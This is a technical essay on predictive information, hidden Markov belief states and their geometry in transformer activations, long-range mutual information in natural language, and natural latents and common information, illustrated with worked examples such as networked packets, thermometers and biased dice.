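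Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion spins, each of which points up or down and influences others. In the first chain, the influence between neighbours always had the same strength, so only the latest spin helped to predict the next, and the predictive information stayed constant regardless of how many spins were observed. In the second, they redrew this strength every 400,000 spins. Longer stretches of spins gave better estimates of the current strength, and the predictive information grew logarithmically with length. In the third, spins also influenced distant ones, with strengths that were redrawn just as often and were typically weaker at longer distances. Longer stretches revealed ever weaker influences, and the predictive information grew as a power of the length.

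These kinds of growth give us three grades of compactness. The bits in the table are rough values for one example of each.

| Grade | Example | 100,000 observations | 10 billion observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Spins with a fixed influence between neighbours | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Logarithmic | A coin of unknown bias | 8 | 16 |
| Power-law | A jagged unknown curve | 230 | 72,000 |

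In general, K parameters give about (K/2)·log₂ N bits. Hayashi and Tan found that an approximate summary needs this much memory. The centre of a Cauchy distribution is therefore in the same grade as the centre of a normal distribution.

A curve is in the power-law grade because more data let us learn new coefficients as well as refine the old ones. With K parameters, the N-th draw adds about K/(2N) bits. If K grows like N^ν, each draw adds about N^(ν−1) bits, and the total over all draws grows like N^ν. Putting K = N^ν directly into the formula above gives N^ν·log N instead, which Bialek and colleagues warn can overcount because the data reveal less about coefficients that enter late.

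They carried out a full calculation for one kind of curve. Their prior treats the logarithm of the density like a stretched string, penalizing steep slopes, and the predictive information comes to about

0.72 · √(N·L/l) bits,

where L is the length of the range and l sets the scale of smoothness. The table uses L = l. The result is proportional to the number of bins that the data can support, which grows like √N. It also agrees with our coefficient count, because typical curves under this prior are as jagged as a random walk, for which s = 1/2 and n^(1/(2s+1)) is √n. Bialek and colleagues expected smoother curves to have smaller powers and higher dimensions to have larger ones, but could not do the exact calculation for those cases.

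The grades describe long-run growth, and their order can be different for the amount of data we have. By a rough calculation, the jagged curve has less predictive information than a model with 1,000 parameters until there are about 400 million draws. There may also never be enough data for the predictive information of a model with a finite number of parameters to start growing logarithmically. Bialek and colleagues estimate that a 10-square-millimetre patch of the brain area for recognizing objects has about 5 billion synapses. At three eye movements a second, ten years of waking life provide at most about a billion examples, fewer than one per synapse. They suggest it may be more useful to think of such a system as learning a curve than as estimating a fixed list of parameters.

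## Predicting a sequence from its past

When draws are independent, earlier draws help predict later ones only by revealing unknown parameters. Most real sequences also have a current state that affects what comes next. For example, a forecaster who knows a region's climate perfectly still needs to know today's weather to predict tomorrow's.

### Tracking a hidden state

Suppose packets of data travel over a network link that is either clear or congested. We can't observe the link, only whether each packet arrives late or on time. A packet is late with probability 0.8 if the link is congested and 0.2 if it is clear, and after each packet the link switches state with probability 0.2. This is a *hidden Markov process*, in which a hidden state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state, and produces a visible symbol at each step. We assume we know all the probabilities.

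The *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. With two hidden states it comes down to one number, b, the probability that the link is congested when the next packet sets out. A late packet changes b in two steps:

c = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1−b)), and then new b = 0.8c + 0.2(1−c).

The formula for c is Bayes' rule, and the formula for the new b allows for a switch. For a packet that arrives on time, 0.8 and 0.2 change places in the formula for c. Starting from b = 0.5, two late packets and one on time give:

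| Packet | b before | c | b after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| Late | 0.680 | 0.895 | 0.737 |
| On time | 0.737 | 0.412 | 0.447 |

If the packets had come in the order late, on time, late, b would have ended at 0.640. The number of late packets is therefore not a sufficient summary, whereas the number of heads was sufficient for the coin.

With n hidden states, the belief state consists of n probabilities that add up to 1, so n−1 numbers specify it. These numbers summarize a past of any length exactly, because once we know the current hidden state, the past gives no further information about the future.

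This summary is less compact than it looks. After a late packet, b always lies between 0.539 and 0.755, and after one that is on time, between 0.245 and 0.461. Anyone who knows b exactly can therefore tell whether the last packet was late. By reversing the update, they can find the previous b and do the same for the packet before, until they have recovered the whole record in order, just as they could by separating interleaved digits. The number of possible values of b doubles with every packet. In the long run these values form a fractal, with a gap in the middle, a smaller gap in the middle of each half, and so on.

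The exact summary is one coordinate, but specifying it takes an unlimited number of bits, nearly all of them useless for prediction. The past can affect the future only through the current hidden state, so the predictive information is at most log₂ n bits, or 1 bit for the link. By a rough calculation, the link's actual figure is about 0.05 bits. Rounding b to two decimal places loses only about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per prediction.

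Rounding causes little error because the influence of old evidence fades. The chance of a switch shrinks any difference between two beliefs, measured in log-odds, log(b/(1−b)), by at least 40 percent per packet. Two observers who share a model but start from different beliefs will therefore soon agree if they watch the same packets.

### Predictive states

The hidden states may not be unique, since different hidden mechanisms can generate the same process. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, avoids this ambiguity by defining states through their predictions. Two pasts belong to the same *predictive state*, or causal state, if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The current predictive state is the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future. Its entropy, called the *statistical complexity* of the process, is the average number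 of bits an exact predictor must store.

Some processes have a small statistical complexity. For example, one artificial source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Once an observer has worked out the current position in the pattern, they can always keep track of it. In the long run there are three equally common predictive states, one for each position, so the statistical complexity is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

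For the network link, the next packet is late with probability 0.2 + 0.6b, so each value of b is a separate predictive state and the statistical complexity is infinite. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) explain in *Divergent Predictive States* that even a process with a few hidden states typically has uncountably many predictive states, a difficulty David Blackwell first found in the 1950s. The number can stay finite when the present hidden state and the visible symbol together determine the next hidden state, as they do in the repeating pattern.

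There can be infinitely many beliefs about the hidden state but only finitely many predictive states. Jurgens and Crutchfield give an example with two hidden states in which the beliefs form a fractal, but every belief gives the same prediction. The output is a series of fair coin flips, so the best summary of its past contains no information. They describe such cases as rare and easy to detect.

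We can compare processes whose statistical complexity is infinite by how fast the required memory grows with precision. If we divide the space of beliefs into cells of width ε, the entropy of the occupied cell grows like d·log₂(1/ε) as ε shrinks. The coefficient d is called the *statistical complexity dimension*, and it is at most n−1. For two hidden states, d is the entropy per symbol divided by the average rate at which updates bring nearby beliefs together, as long as the ranges of b after different symbols don't overlap. By a rough calculation, d is about 0.66 for the network link, so each extra decimal place of b takes about 2.2 bits. If the link switched with probability 0.1 instead, the ranges would overlap and the formula would give only an upper limit on d.

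### Belief states inside transformers

Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. If a transformer predicts a hidden Markov process well, we might expect to find the belief state in this list.

There is also reason to expect its geometry there. As *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out, the probability of any continuation is a linear function of the belief state, so two pasts with nearly the same beliefs must lead to similar predictions. With three hidden states, belief states lie in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. With more hidden states, they lie in a *simplex*, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle.

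Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on such processes. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and the beliefs about which state it is in form a fractal. They used linear regression to find a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations reproduced this fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the regression found no structure.

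For Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the beliefs, so the network might have been tracking only the probabilities. Another process produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction but different predictions for later tokens. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between beliefs with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had therefore kept information about later tokens, but this was visible only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all its layers.

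In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six large open models on hidden Markov processes that the models had not been trained on. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, 30 of them designed for the study. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear formula fitted at 1,000 positions could recover the belief state from the activations at 4,000 others, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for the best layer.

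A high R² on its own is weak evidence. For the network link, knowing only whether the last packet was late explains about 84 percent of the variance in b. But Balcells and colleagues also tested how well simpler information, such as the next-token probabilities, could explain the activations. The belief state's advantage over these alternatives followed the theoretical prediction across the 40 processes, including Mess3, where it had no advantage. They also replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief. Predictions stayed about as good when they inserted the correct belief but became much worse when they inserted an unrelated one. Some results were weaker or absent for the smallest model.

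Belief states are harder to test for in ordinary prose because nobody knows the true hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tests an intermediate case, in which a language model writes ordinary text while the experimenters steer it according to a hidden variable they chose. Transformers trained on this text also learn the belief geometry.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for geometric representations of belief in Gemma-2-9B, a pretrained language model. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activations of one layer into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson then grouped related features and selected 13 groups whose joint activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. If the position inside this shape represents a belief, it should predict the model's next-token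 probabilities better than any single feature does.

Five of the 13 groups passed this test near the corners or in the interior, and two of those five passed in both places. The three control groups, made of randomly chosen features, all failed. With so few controls, this difference is weak evidence. If the five passes were spread at random among all 16 groups, all three controls would fail about 29 percent of the time.

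Levinson also tried to push the model's text towards particular corners. The best result among the five groups came from the one whose corners seem to stand for the first, second and third person. Another language model judged that the text matched the intended corner 42 percent of the time, compared with up to 36 percent for the controls. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Large models can track beliefs about simple processes that appear in a prompt, but we don't yet know how much of their processing of prose takes this form.

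### Hilberg's conjecture

In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text, and found that their uncertainty kept falling as they saw more of the preceding text, up to about 100 letters. Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results in 1990. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) reports that Hilberg saw a dozen points on a roughly straight line and conjectured that the entropy of n characters grows like √n. Taken literally, the conjecture implies that each new letter eventually adds almost no information.

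Researchers now usually test a weaker version, in which the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of n characters grows like n^β, for some β between 0 and 1. In this version, each character can add a steady amount of new information. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) contrasts this growth with the logarithmic growth of sources with a fixed number of parameters.

A family of artificial sources called Santa Fe processes shows how power-law growth can arise. Each source has an endless list of yes-or-no facts, each settled in advance by a coin flip. It produces a text in which every statement picks a fact at random and reports it correctly. If the k-th fact comes up with probability proportional to 1/k², then by a rough calculation two blocks of 10,000 statements have about 80 facts in common, and two blocks of a million have about 800. Each shared fact is one bit of mutual information. The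 rule behind the text is simple, but a reader keeps meeting new facts that will come up again later, so no fixed amount of memory is enough to predict the text as well as possible. Dębowski argues that human texts have this kind of growth if they repeatedly describe some infinitely complicated subject, and connects it to how a text's vocabulary grows with its length.

### Measuring the shared information

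It isn't possible to estimate the probabilities of long passages by counting, because almost no long passage occurs twice. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, used language models instead. A model can assign a probability q to the second half Y of a text, with or without the first half X as context. Averaging

log₂ q(Y | X) − log₂ q(Y)

over many texts gives an estimate of the mutual information. They also used an estimator that replaces the second term with the average score of Y after the first half of some other text. With the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, both methods gave power laws over thousands of tokens for books published before 1919 and for Wikipedia.

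*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended the measurement to windows of about 100 kilobytes (about 100,000 characters), using four open models and 500 documents from each of two collections. The exponent β was 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific papers.

| Method | Length of text | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|
| Hilberg's reading of Shannon's experiment | up to 100 characters | about 0.5 |
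| Compression programs | millions of tokens | 0.94–0.95 |
| Language models (2025) | thousands of tokens | 0.57–0.76 |
| Language models (2026) | windows of about 100 kilobytes | 0.56–0.66 |

Chen and colleagues think the figure from compression programs is too high, because a program's failure to compress a text fully can look like shared information.

The two blocks have to be long, because the information shared by two single tokens can be misleading. Suppose every token in a text is a copy of the first. One token then summarizes the whole past, and the information shared by the two halves of the text doesn't grow as the text gets longer. Yet two tokens a million positions apart share as much information as two adjacent ones, which looks like a strong long-range dependence.

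Lufkin and colleagues also found that doubling both windows multiplied the shared information by about the same factor whatever their size. When they rearranged chunks of the more distant preceding text, the shared information grew more slowly, so the order of the material matters as well as its topic and vocabulary. Computer code and formal mathematical proofs did not follow a single power law like this. For code, each doubling of the context was about equally useful up to roughly a kilobyte, after which the benefit started to shrink.

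### The memory a reader needs

If the power law holds at all lengths, no summary of fixed size in bits can capture everything in a text that bears on its continuation. Chen and colleagues turn this into a condition on language models. Let z be everything a model stores about the past apart from the current token. Any influence of the first half on the model's predictions for the second has to pass through z and that token, so the mutual information the model can capture is at most

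C·dim(z) + log M,

where dim(z) is the number of stored values, C limits the information in each, and M is the number of possible tokens. To keep up with texts of length L, dim(z) must therefore grow at least as fast as L^β.

A standard transformer stores new values for every token, so its memory grows in proportion to L, faster than the bound requires. State space models such as Mamba have a fixed-size memory, which must eventually become too small as L grows unless the model gets bigger. In an experiment on old books, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 transformer and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model did about equally well near the start of 4,096-token passages, but GPT-2 did better near the end.

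The bound is unlikely to explain this difference. Lufkin and colleagues estimated that the mutual information between adjacent windows of books is at least about 101 bits for windows of 1 kilobyte, 600 bits for 16 kilobytes and 1,282 bits for 64 kilobytes. The last figure is about 0.25% of the window's size. Even if the power law continued, windows would have to be as long as several thousand books to share more than a million bits. The small Mamba model can store about 590,000 numbers, so its difficulty with a few thousand tokens probably comes from how well it uses its memory.

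These figures still rule out any simple hidden Markov process as a model of prose. A process with n hidden states has at most log₂ n bits of predictive information, so matching the 64-kilobyte figure would take at least 2^1282 states, or about 10^386. The belief state would be a finite list of numbers, but too long to be useful.

The bound is also only a minimum size for a summary, and the exact summary of the network link can exceed it by any amount. Nobody has shown that a summary of about 1,300 bits could capture nearly all the information in a 64-kilobyte passage that helps predict what follows.

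### How far the estimates depend on the models

The difference between the two log-probabilities can be higher or lower than the true mutual information, because the model makes errors in both terms. Chen and colleagues expect it to be too low for long texts, since using distant context well is harder than predicting a passage without context, so they think the true exponent is higher than their estimates. In their tests, the mutual information estimates for long texts were lower with DeepSeek V3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with the largest Llama.

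The 2026 results don't clearly support this argument. The four models gave nearly identical curves, but in both model families and both collections the larger model gave the lower exponent. For books, the exponent was 0.60 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.65 with the 8-billion-parameter version. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured a related quantity, the rate at which uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows, and found the same exponent with different architectures. Agreement between models makes it less likely that the power law is a quirk of one network, but the models could all share a weakness with long contexts.

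The lower limits of Lufkin and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they hold in principle even if the model's probabilities are wrong. But between 16 and 64 kilobytes, they grow with an exponent of only about 0.55 for books and 0.43 for scientific papers. This may be because the limits get looser as the windows get longer, but the underlying growth could also be slowing. Measurements over a limited range of lengths cannot show that the growth never stops.

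The answer also depends on which collection of texts the probabilities describe. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) asks whether the probabilities should cover one register of a language or all of them. A newcomer reading the first half of a novel learns about its author, period and genre as well as its plot. Someone who already knows the author's other books learns less from the first half that helps predict the second, so the two readers have different amounts to remember.

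## Two noisy views of the same thing

Two observers can agree completely about how data arise and still see different data about the same object.

Suppose Alice and Bob each put a thermometer in the same bath. The bath's temperature T varies from day to day, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3°C. Each thermometer adds its own independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1°C. We call Alice's reading X₁ and Bob's X₂. Their correlation ρ is the share of each reading's variance that comes from T, which is 9/10.

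The mutual information between the readings is −½ log₂(1−ρ²), or about 1.2 bits. But we can't tell from this figure whether any variable carries those 1.2 bits, or whether Alice and Bob could both know its value.

### The two conditions

A natural latent Λ over X₁ and X₂ must satisfy two conditions. *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ. *Redundancy* means that each of them determines Λ by itself. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows its colour.

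Real systems rarely meet both conditions exactly, so we measure the shortfall in bits:

- The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the dependence between the readings that Λ leaves unexplained.
- The redundancy errors are I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂). Each is what one reading still tells about Λ to someone who already has the other.

A stricter version of redundancy counts all the remaining uncertainty about Λ, which is H(Λ|X₁) for Alice and H(Λ|X₂) for Bob. The two versions differ if Λ contains irrelevant noise. Suppose Λ combines a bit that both observers can see with the result of a coin toss in another room. Neither observer's data contain any information about the toss, so the first version ignores it, but the stricter version counts it as a full bit of error. Latents that do well on the first version are *stochastic* natural latents, and those that do well on the stricter one are *deterministic*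 natural latents.

If H(Λ|X₁) is low, Alice can usually name the value of Λ, although the post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves this open. If she always guesses the likeliest value given X₁, she is right with probability at least 2^(−H(Λ|X₁)). For the majority in a batch of 1,000 coin flips, where H(Λ|X₁) was 0.058 bits, that probability is at least 96 percent.

In the bath, the obvious candidate for Λ is T itself. It mediates exactly, because the thermometers' errors are independent, but it is not fully redundant. Alice's reading leaves T with a variance of 0.90, and adding Bob's reduces this to 0.47. The redundancy error is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these variances, or 0.46 bits. The stricter error is infinite, because no reading can determine all the digits of a real number. A deterministic latent would therefore have to be a rounded temperature.

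### When one latent must be a function of another

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem shows why these two conditions matter. Suppose two scientists each build a model of both readings. Their models make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different latents, as long as each latent mediates. By the theorem, the first scientist's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whichever latent the second uses, exactly when the first's latent is natural.

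The latent has to be natural. X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, and so does X₂, so the other scientist might use either reading as a latent. A latent that is guaranteed to be a function of whichever one they use must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, and therefore satisfies redundancy.

For the other direction, let M be any latent that mediates, perhaps imperfectly, and let Λ be one that each reading determines to within ε bits. Then

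H(Λ|M) = I(Λ;X₂|M) + H(Λ|M,X₂).

The last term is at most ε, because X₂ alone nearly determines Λ. The first term on the right is at most

I(X₁,Λ;X₂|M) = I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(Λ;X₂|M,X₁),

which is M's mediation error plus at most another ε. So M determines Λ to within its mediation error plus 2ε. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the result in this language for both the stochastic and the deterministic version.

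The bias mediates exactly between the two batches of coin flips, so it determines the majority in the first batch to within 0.12 bits. That majority is an exact function of the first batch, so one of the two ε's is zero and the bound improves to 0.058 bits.

By the theorem, a natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. Any other mediator determines it, and it determines any other redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same variables therefore determine each other, so they are the same summary in different encodings. This is close to what the second claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis requires.

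The guarantee holds only if the scientists make exactly the same predictions (small disagreements raise a separate problem) and divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. A natural latent also has to exist, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that often none does.

### What both can extract and what an explanation costs

Information theorists in the 1970s studied a closely related question, how much two variables have in common. *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation* (Tan, 2021) presents two main answers, one by Peter Gács and János Körner and the other by Aaron Wyner.

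Gács and Körner's common information, K, is the largest entropy of any variable that Alice can compute from X₁ and Bob can compute from X₂ with answers that always match. If the readings take finitely many values, we can find K by linking a value of X₁ to a value of X₂ whenever the two can occur together. Alice and Bob must give the same answer at both ends of every link, so the most they can agree on is which connected group of values contains their readings. If every combination is possible, there is only one group and K is zero.

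Wyner's common information, C, is the smallest value of I(Λ;X₁,X₂) over all Λ that mediate exactly, meaning that they completely explain the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Suppose two machines in separate places have to produce a long series of pairs with the right joint distribution, X₁ on one machine and X₂ on the other. If each has an unlimited supply of private randomness, C is the number of shared random bits they need per pair.

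Mutual information lies between the two:

K ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ C.

If X₁ and X₂ each determine a variable V, they share at least the H(V) bits in it, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because all the information X₁ has about X₂ passes through the mediator, so the mediator must carry at least that much.

Wyner started from a case in which K, I and C are equal. In this case, X₁ consists of V and some private data, X₂ consists of V and other private data, and V and the two sets of private data are mutually independent. Then V is the common part, K = I = C = H(V), and V is an exact natural latent.

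In general, an exact natural latent exists only if the three quantities coincide. If Λ is an exact deterministic one, both sides can compute it, so H(Λ) is at most K. It also mediates, so C is at most H(Λ). Since K can't exceed C, all three are equal. An exact stochastic latent leads to the same conclusion once we strip out its irrelevant noise. Conversely, let V be the largest variable that both sides can compute. Then

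I(X₁;X₂) = H(V) + I(X₁;X₂|V),

so if K = I, nothing is left for the last term and V mediates. (If the readings are independent, all three quantities are zero and a constant is a natural latent, though not a useful one.)

Even the smallest amount of noise can make the three quantities differ. Suppose Alice sees a fair bit and Bob sees a copy, except that 1 percent of the time a fresh coin toss replaces Bob's copy. Their bits differ once in 200 times on average. All four combinations of their bits are possible, so K falls from 1 bit to 0, while the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits.

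| Bob's bit | K | I | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh toss 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Flipped 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

In the last row, the best mediator is a hidden fair bit. Alice and Bob each see a noisy copy of it that is wrong 5.3 percent of the time, so their copies differ 10 percent of the time. The hidden bit carries 0.873 bits of information about the two copies to explain 0.531 bits of dependence between them.

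K stays at zero even if Alice and Bob observe many such pairs, drawn independently, and need to agree only with a probability that tends to 1. Repeated noisy observations of the same hidden bit would help them agree, because each could take a majority vote, much as the two observers of the coin could usually agree on whether it favours heads.

### The sum rule

Mediation and redundancy pull against each other, and an identity from 2026 shows by how much. We can expand two pieces of mutual information with the chain rule:

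I(Λ;X₁,X₂) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)

I(X₁,Λ;X₂) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

Solving each line for its redundancy error and adding the results cancels I(Λ;X₂). This leaves

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The total redundancy error is therefore the information Λ carries beyond what the readings share, plus the dependence between the readings that Λ leaves unexplained. This holds for any latent and any distribution for which these quantities are finite.

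If mediation is exact, the last term is zero and the smallest possible value of I(Λ;X₁,X₂) is C. The two redundancy errors then sum to at least C − I. For the bit that is flipped 10 percent of the time, this lower bound is 0.342 bits, an average of 0.171 bits per observer.

For normally distributed readings with correlation ρ, Wyner's common information is

C = ½ log₂[(1+ρ)/(1−ρ)],

and the bath temperature T achieves this minimum. C − I comes to log₂(1+ρ), so the redundancy error at exact mediation is at least ½ log₂(1+ρ) for one observer or the other. At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.46 bits, the same as we found by comparing variances.

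We can reduce the redundancy errors by letting Λ leave some correlation r between the readings unexplained. The mediation error is then −½ log₂(1−r²). Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar showed that a latent with this mediation error must carry at least

½ log₂[ (1+ρ)(1−r) / ((1−ρ)(1+r)) ]

bits about the readings. Putting this into the sum rule, most of the factors cancel, and the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least

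½ log₂[(1+ρ)/(1+r)].

A blurred version of the temperature, Λ, reaches this limit for both observers at once. If r is 0, Λ is the temperature itself, and if r equals ρ, the blur is so strong that Λ contains no information about the temperature.

The trade-off is steepest near exact mediation. At ρ = 0.9, a summary that leaves a correlation of 0.3 between the readings has a mediation error of 0.07 bits, under 6 percent of the information they share. Compared with exact mediation, each redundancy error falls from 0.46 to 0.27 bits.

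To keep the worst of the three errors as small as possible, we make them equal. This happens at r = ρ/(1+ρ), where each error is

½ log₂[(1+ρ)²/(1+2ρ)].

The latent that achieves this can be interpreted as the reading of a third thermometer, identical to the other two, in the same bath. Each of the three errors is the dependence between two of the readings given the third. Because the readings are interchangeable, the three errors are equal.

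| Correlation ρ | I | C | Redundancy error per observer, exact mediation | Best balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.9999 | 6.14 | 7.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

As the thermometers improve, the redundancy error of a full explanation rises towards half a bit and the balanced error towards 0.21 bits. With perfect thermometers, both errors would suddenly drop to zero, because Alice and Bob would have the same number. They don't shrink gradually, because a second, equally accurate reading nearly halves the remaining variance however good the thermometers are, and halving the variance provides half a bit of information.

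When the readings are weakly correlated, with ρ below about 0.62, a full explanation gives each observer a redundancy error larger than the information the readings share.

*Introduction*, the opening post of a 2026 series on Gaussian natural latents, notes that this trade-off is linked to Wyner's common information for all distributions, but that it is unclear how much the normal case tells us about others. C rarely has a formula, but a neural network can learn to separate shared information from the rest. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajic, 2026) describes one that does this for computer vision tasks.

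### The biased die

The half-bit error also arises outside the normal distribution. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die n times and record how often it lands on six. The probability of a six explains all the dependence between their records, so it mediates exactly. Its redundancy error is the information Bob's rolls add about that probability for someone who has already seen Alice's. Bob's rolls double the sample, which halves the variance of the posterior if n is large, so the error should again be about half a bit.

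With a uniform prior on the probability, a direct calculation gives 0.42 bits for 10 rolls each, 0.489 for 100 and 0.499 for 1,000. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem suggests the same limit of 0.5 bits for any well-behaved model with one unknown parameter, including the centre of a Cauchy distribution.

With k parameters, the second sample halves the variance in k independent directions, and the error approaches k/2 bits. If Alice and Bob want the probabilities of all six faces, five of which are free to vary, the error is about 2.5 bits.

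How we divide up the data also matters. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is not redundant across individual rolls in the sense used here. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by asking whether any 999 of 1,000 rolls give about the same estimate. But their error bound grows with the number of parts, so they recommend treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as the two views.

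### How much it matters that exact latents are rare

Finite variables that depend on each other can have an exact natural latent only if some combinations of their values are impossible. A table of probabilities drawn at random from a continuous distribution has no zeros, so tables with an exact natural latent have *measure zero*, meaning the chance of drawing one is zero. Mattner found that exact compact summaries are rare among smooth models in a similar, topological sense.

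The lack of an exact natural latent is less of a problem for natural abstractions than it sounds, because the errors can still be small. When a fresh toss replaces 1 percent of Bob's bits, no exact natural latent exists, but Wyner's hidden bit still mediates exactly. Its redundancy error is only 0.02 bits per observer, about 2 percent of the information the bit carries.

The same applies to the half-bit. Suppose the thermometers in the bath have errors of 0.001°C. The true temperature now carries about 12 bits of information about the readings, and neither observer alone can get about 4 percent of that. Alice knows the temperature to within about 0.001°C, and would know it to within 0.0007°C with Bob's reading as well. A third thermometer's reading would carry about 11 bits, with errors of 0.21 bits.

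Alice and Bob could also round their readings to the nearest tenth of a degree. By a rough calculation, their rounded values match about 99 percent of the time. Alice's rounded value contains 7 bits, and Bob's reading leaves only 0.04 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, any latent that fully explains the readings determines this rounded value to within 0.04 bits. The rounded value itself leaves about 4 of the 11 bits of mutual information unexplained, all of them about finer digits. Two minds can therefore share a coarse concept almost perfectly even if they can't quite share the one that explains everything.

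The errors matter more when a latent consists of many quantities, because each quantity adds half a bit. A latent of 1,000 independent temperatures has a redundancy error of nearly 500 bits. The relative error depends on how precisely each view determines each quantity, and it can fall slowly as data accumulate. For the bias of a coin, half a bit is about 10 percent of the information in two batches of 1,000 flips, and about 5 percent of the information in two batches of a million.

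Exact natural latents are rare, but good approximate ones need only two views that each closely determine the same quantities. Weakly related views, such as those with ρ = 0.5, share little information.

### Does a stochastic latent imply a deterministic one?

The temperature and the third thermometer's reading are good natural latents only in the stochastic sense. The current form of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about deterministic ones. It would help to know that a nearly as good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does. The exact case is easy, since we can keep the part that both sides can compute and throw away the noise. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a prize for settling the approximate case.

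When the thermometers are very precise, the mediation error and the two stochastic redundancy errors add up to at least 0.62 bits for any latent, and using the third reading as the latent achieves this minimum. To get a deterministic latent, we can round Alice's reading. Coarser rounding leaves more dependence unexplained, while finer rounding makes the result harder for Bob to guess. By a rough calculation, the best step size is about five times a thermometer's error, which gives a total of about 1.25 bits. Requiring a deterministic latent therefore roughly doubles the total error, however precise the thermometers are.

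The bit flipped 10 percent of the time gives a similar ratio. The best deterministic latent is Alice's bit, with a total error of 0.47 bits. A stochastic latent can reduce the total error to about 0.27 bits if it matches the shared value 96 percent of the time when the two bits agree and is a fair coin flip when they differ.

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that turned a stochastic latent into a deterministic one through a series of steps. The error was supposed to grow by a factor of at most about 9. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen tried to improve this factor but found a fatal flaw in the proof, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. With Lorell's help, they constructed cases in which one of the steps increases the error without limit.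 Wentworth and Lorell then marked the problem as open again.

Harwood and Gillen still believed the claim. For two fair bits, they found that the best deterministic total was never more than 1.82 times the best stochastic one. Long computer searches over other pairs of variables, each with two or three values, turned up no reliable example with a higher ratio.

They also tried to prove the claim using three simple deterministic latents that are always available: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. The best of these has a total error equal to the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). But a reader pointed out that if two strings of 2k random bits share their first k bits and are otherwise independent, those k bits are an exact natural latent, yet all three simple latents have an error of k bits. A general proof therefore needs a way to find the shared part of the data.

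Lorell announced a proof of the claim in *Redux* on 11 August 2026. It was written with the help of language models in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some function of them has deterministic errors that add up to at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error of any latent. One reader had independently written the conjecture in Lean and used Lorell's files to prove that version too, which makes it unlikely that the computer had checked the wrong statement.

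By the end of August, readers had reduced the constant from 1,771 to 698 and then to 96, and had shown that it can't be smaller than 1.948. They had also extended the result to more than two variables, with a bound that depends on the number of variables.

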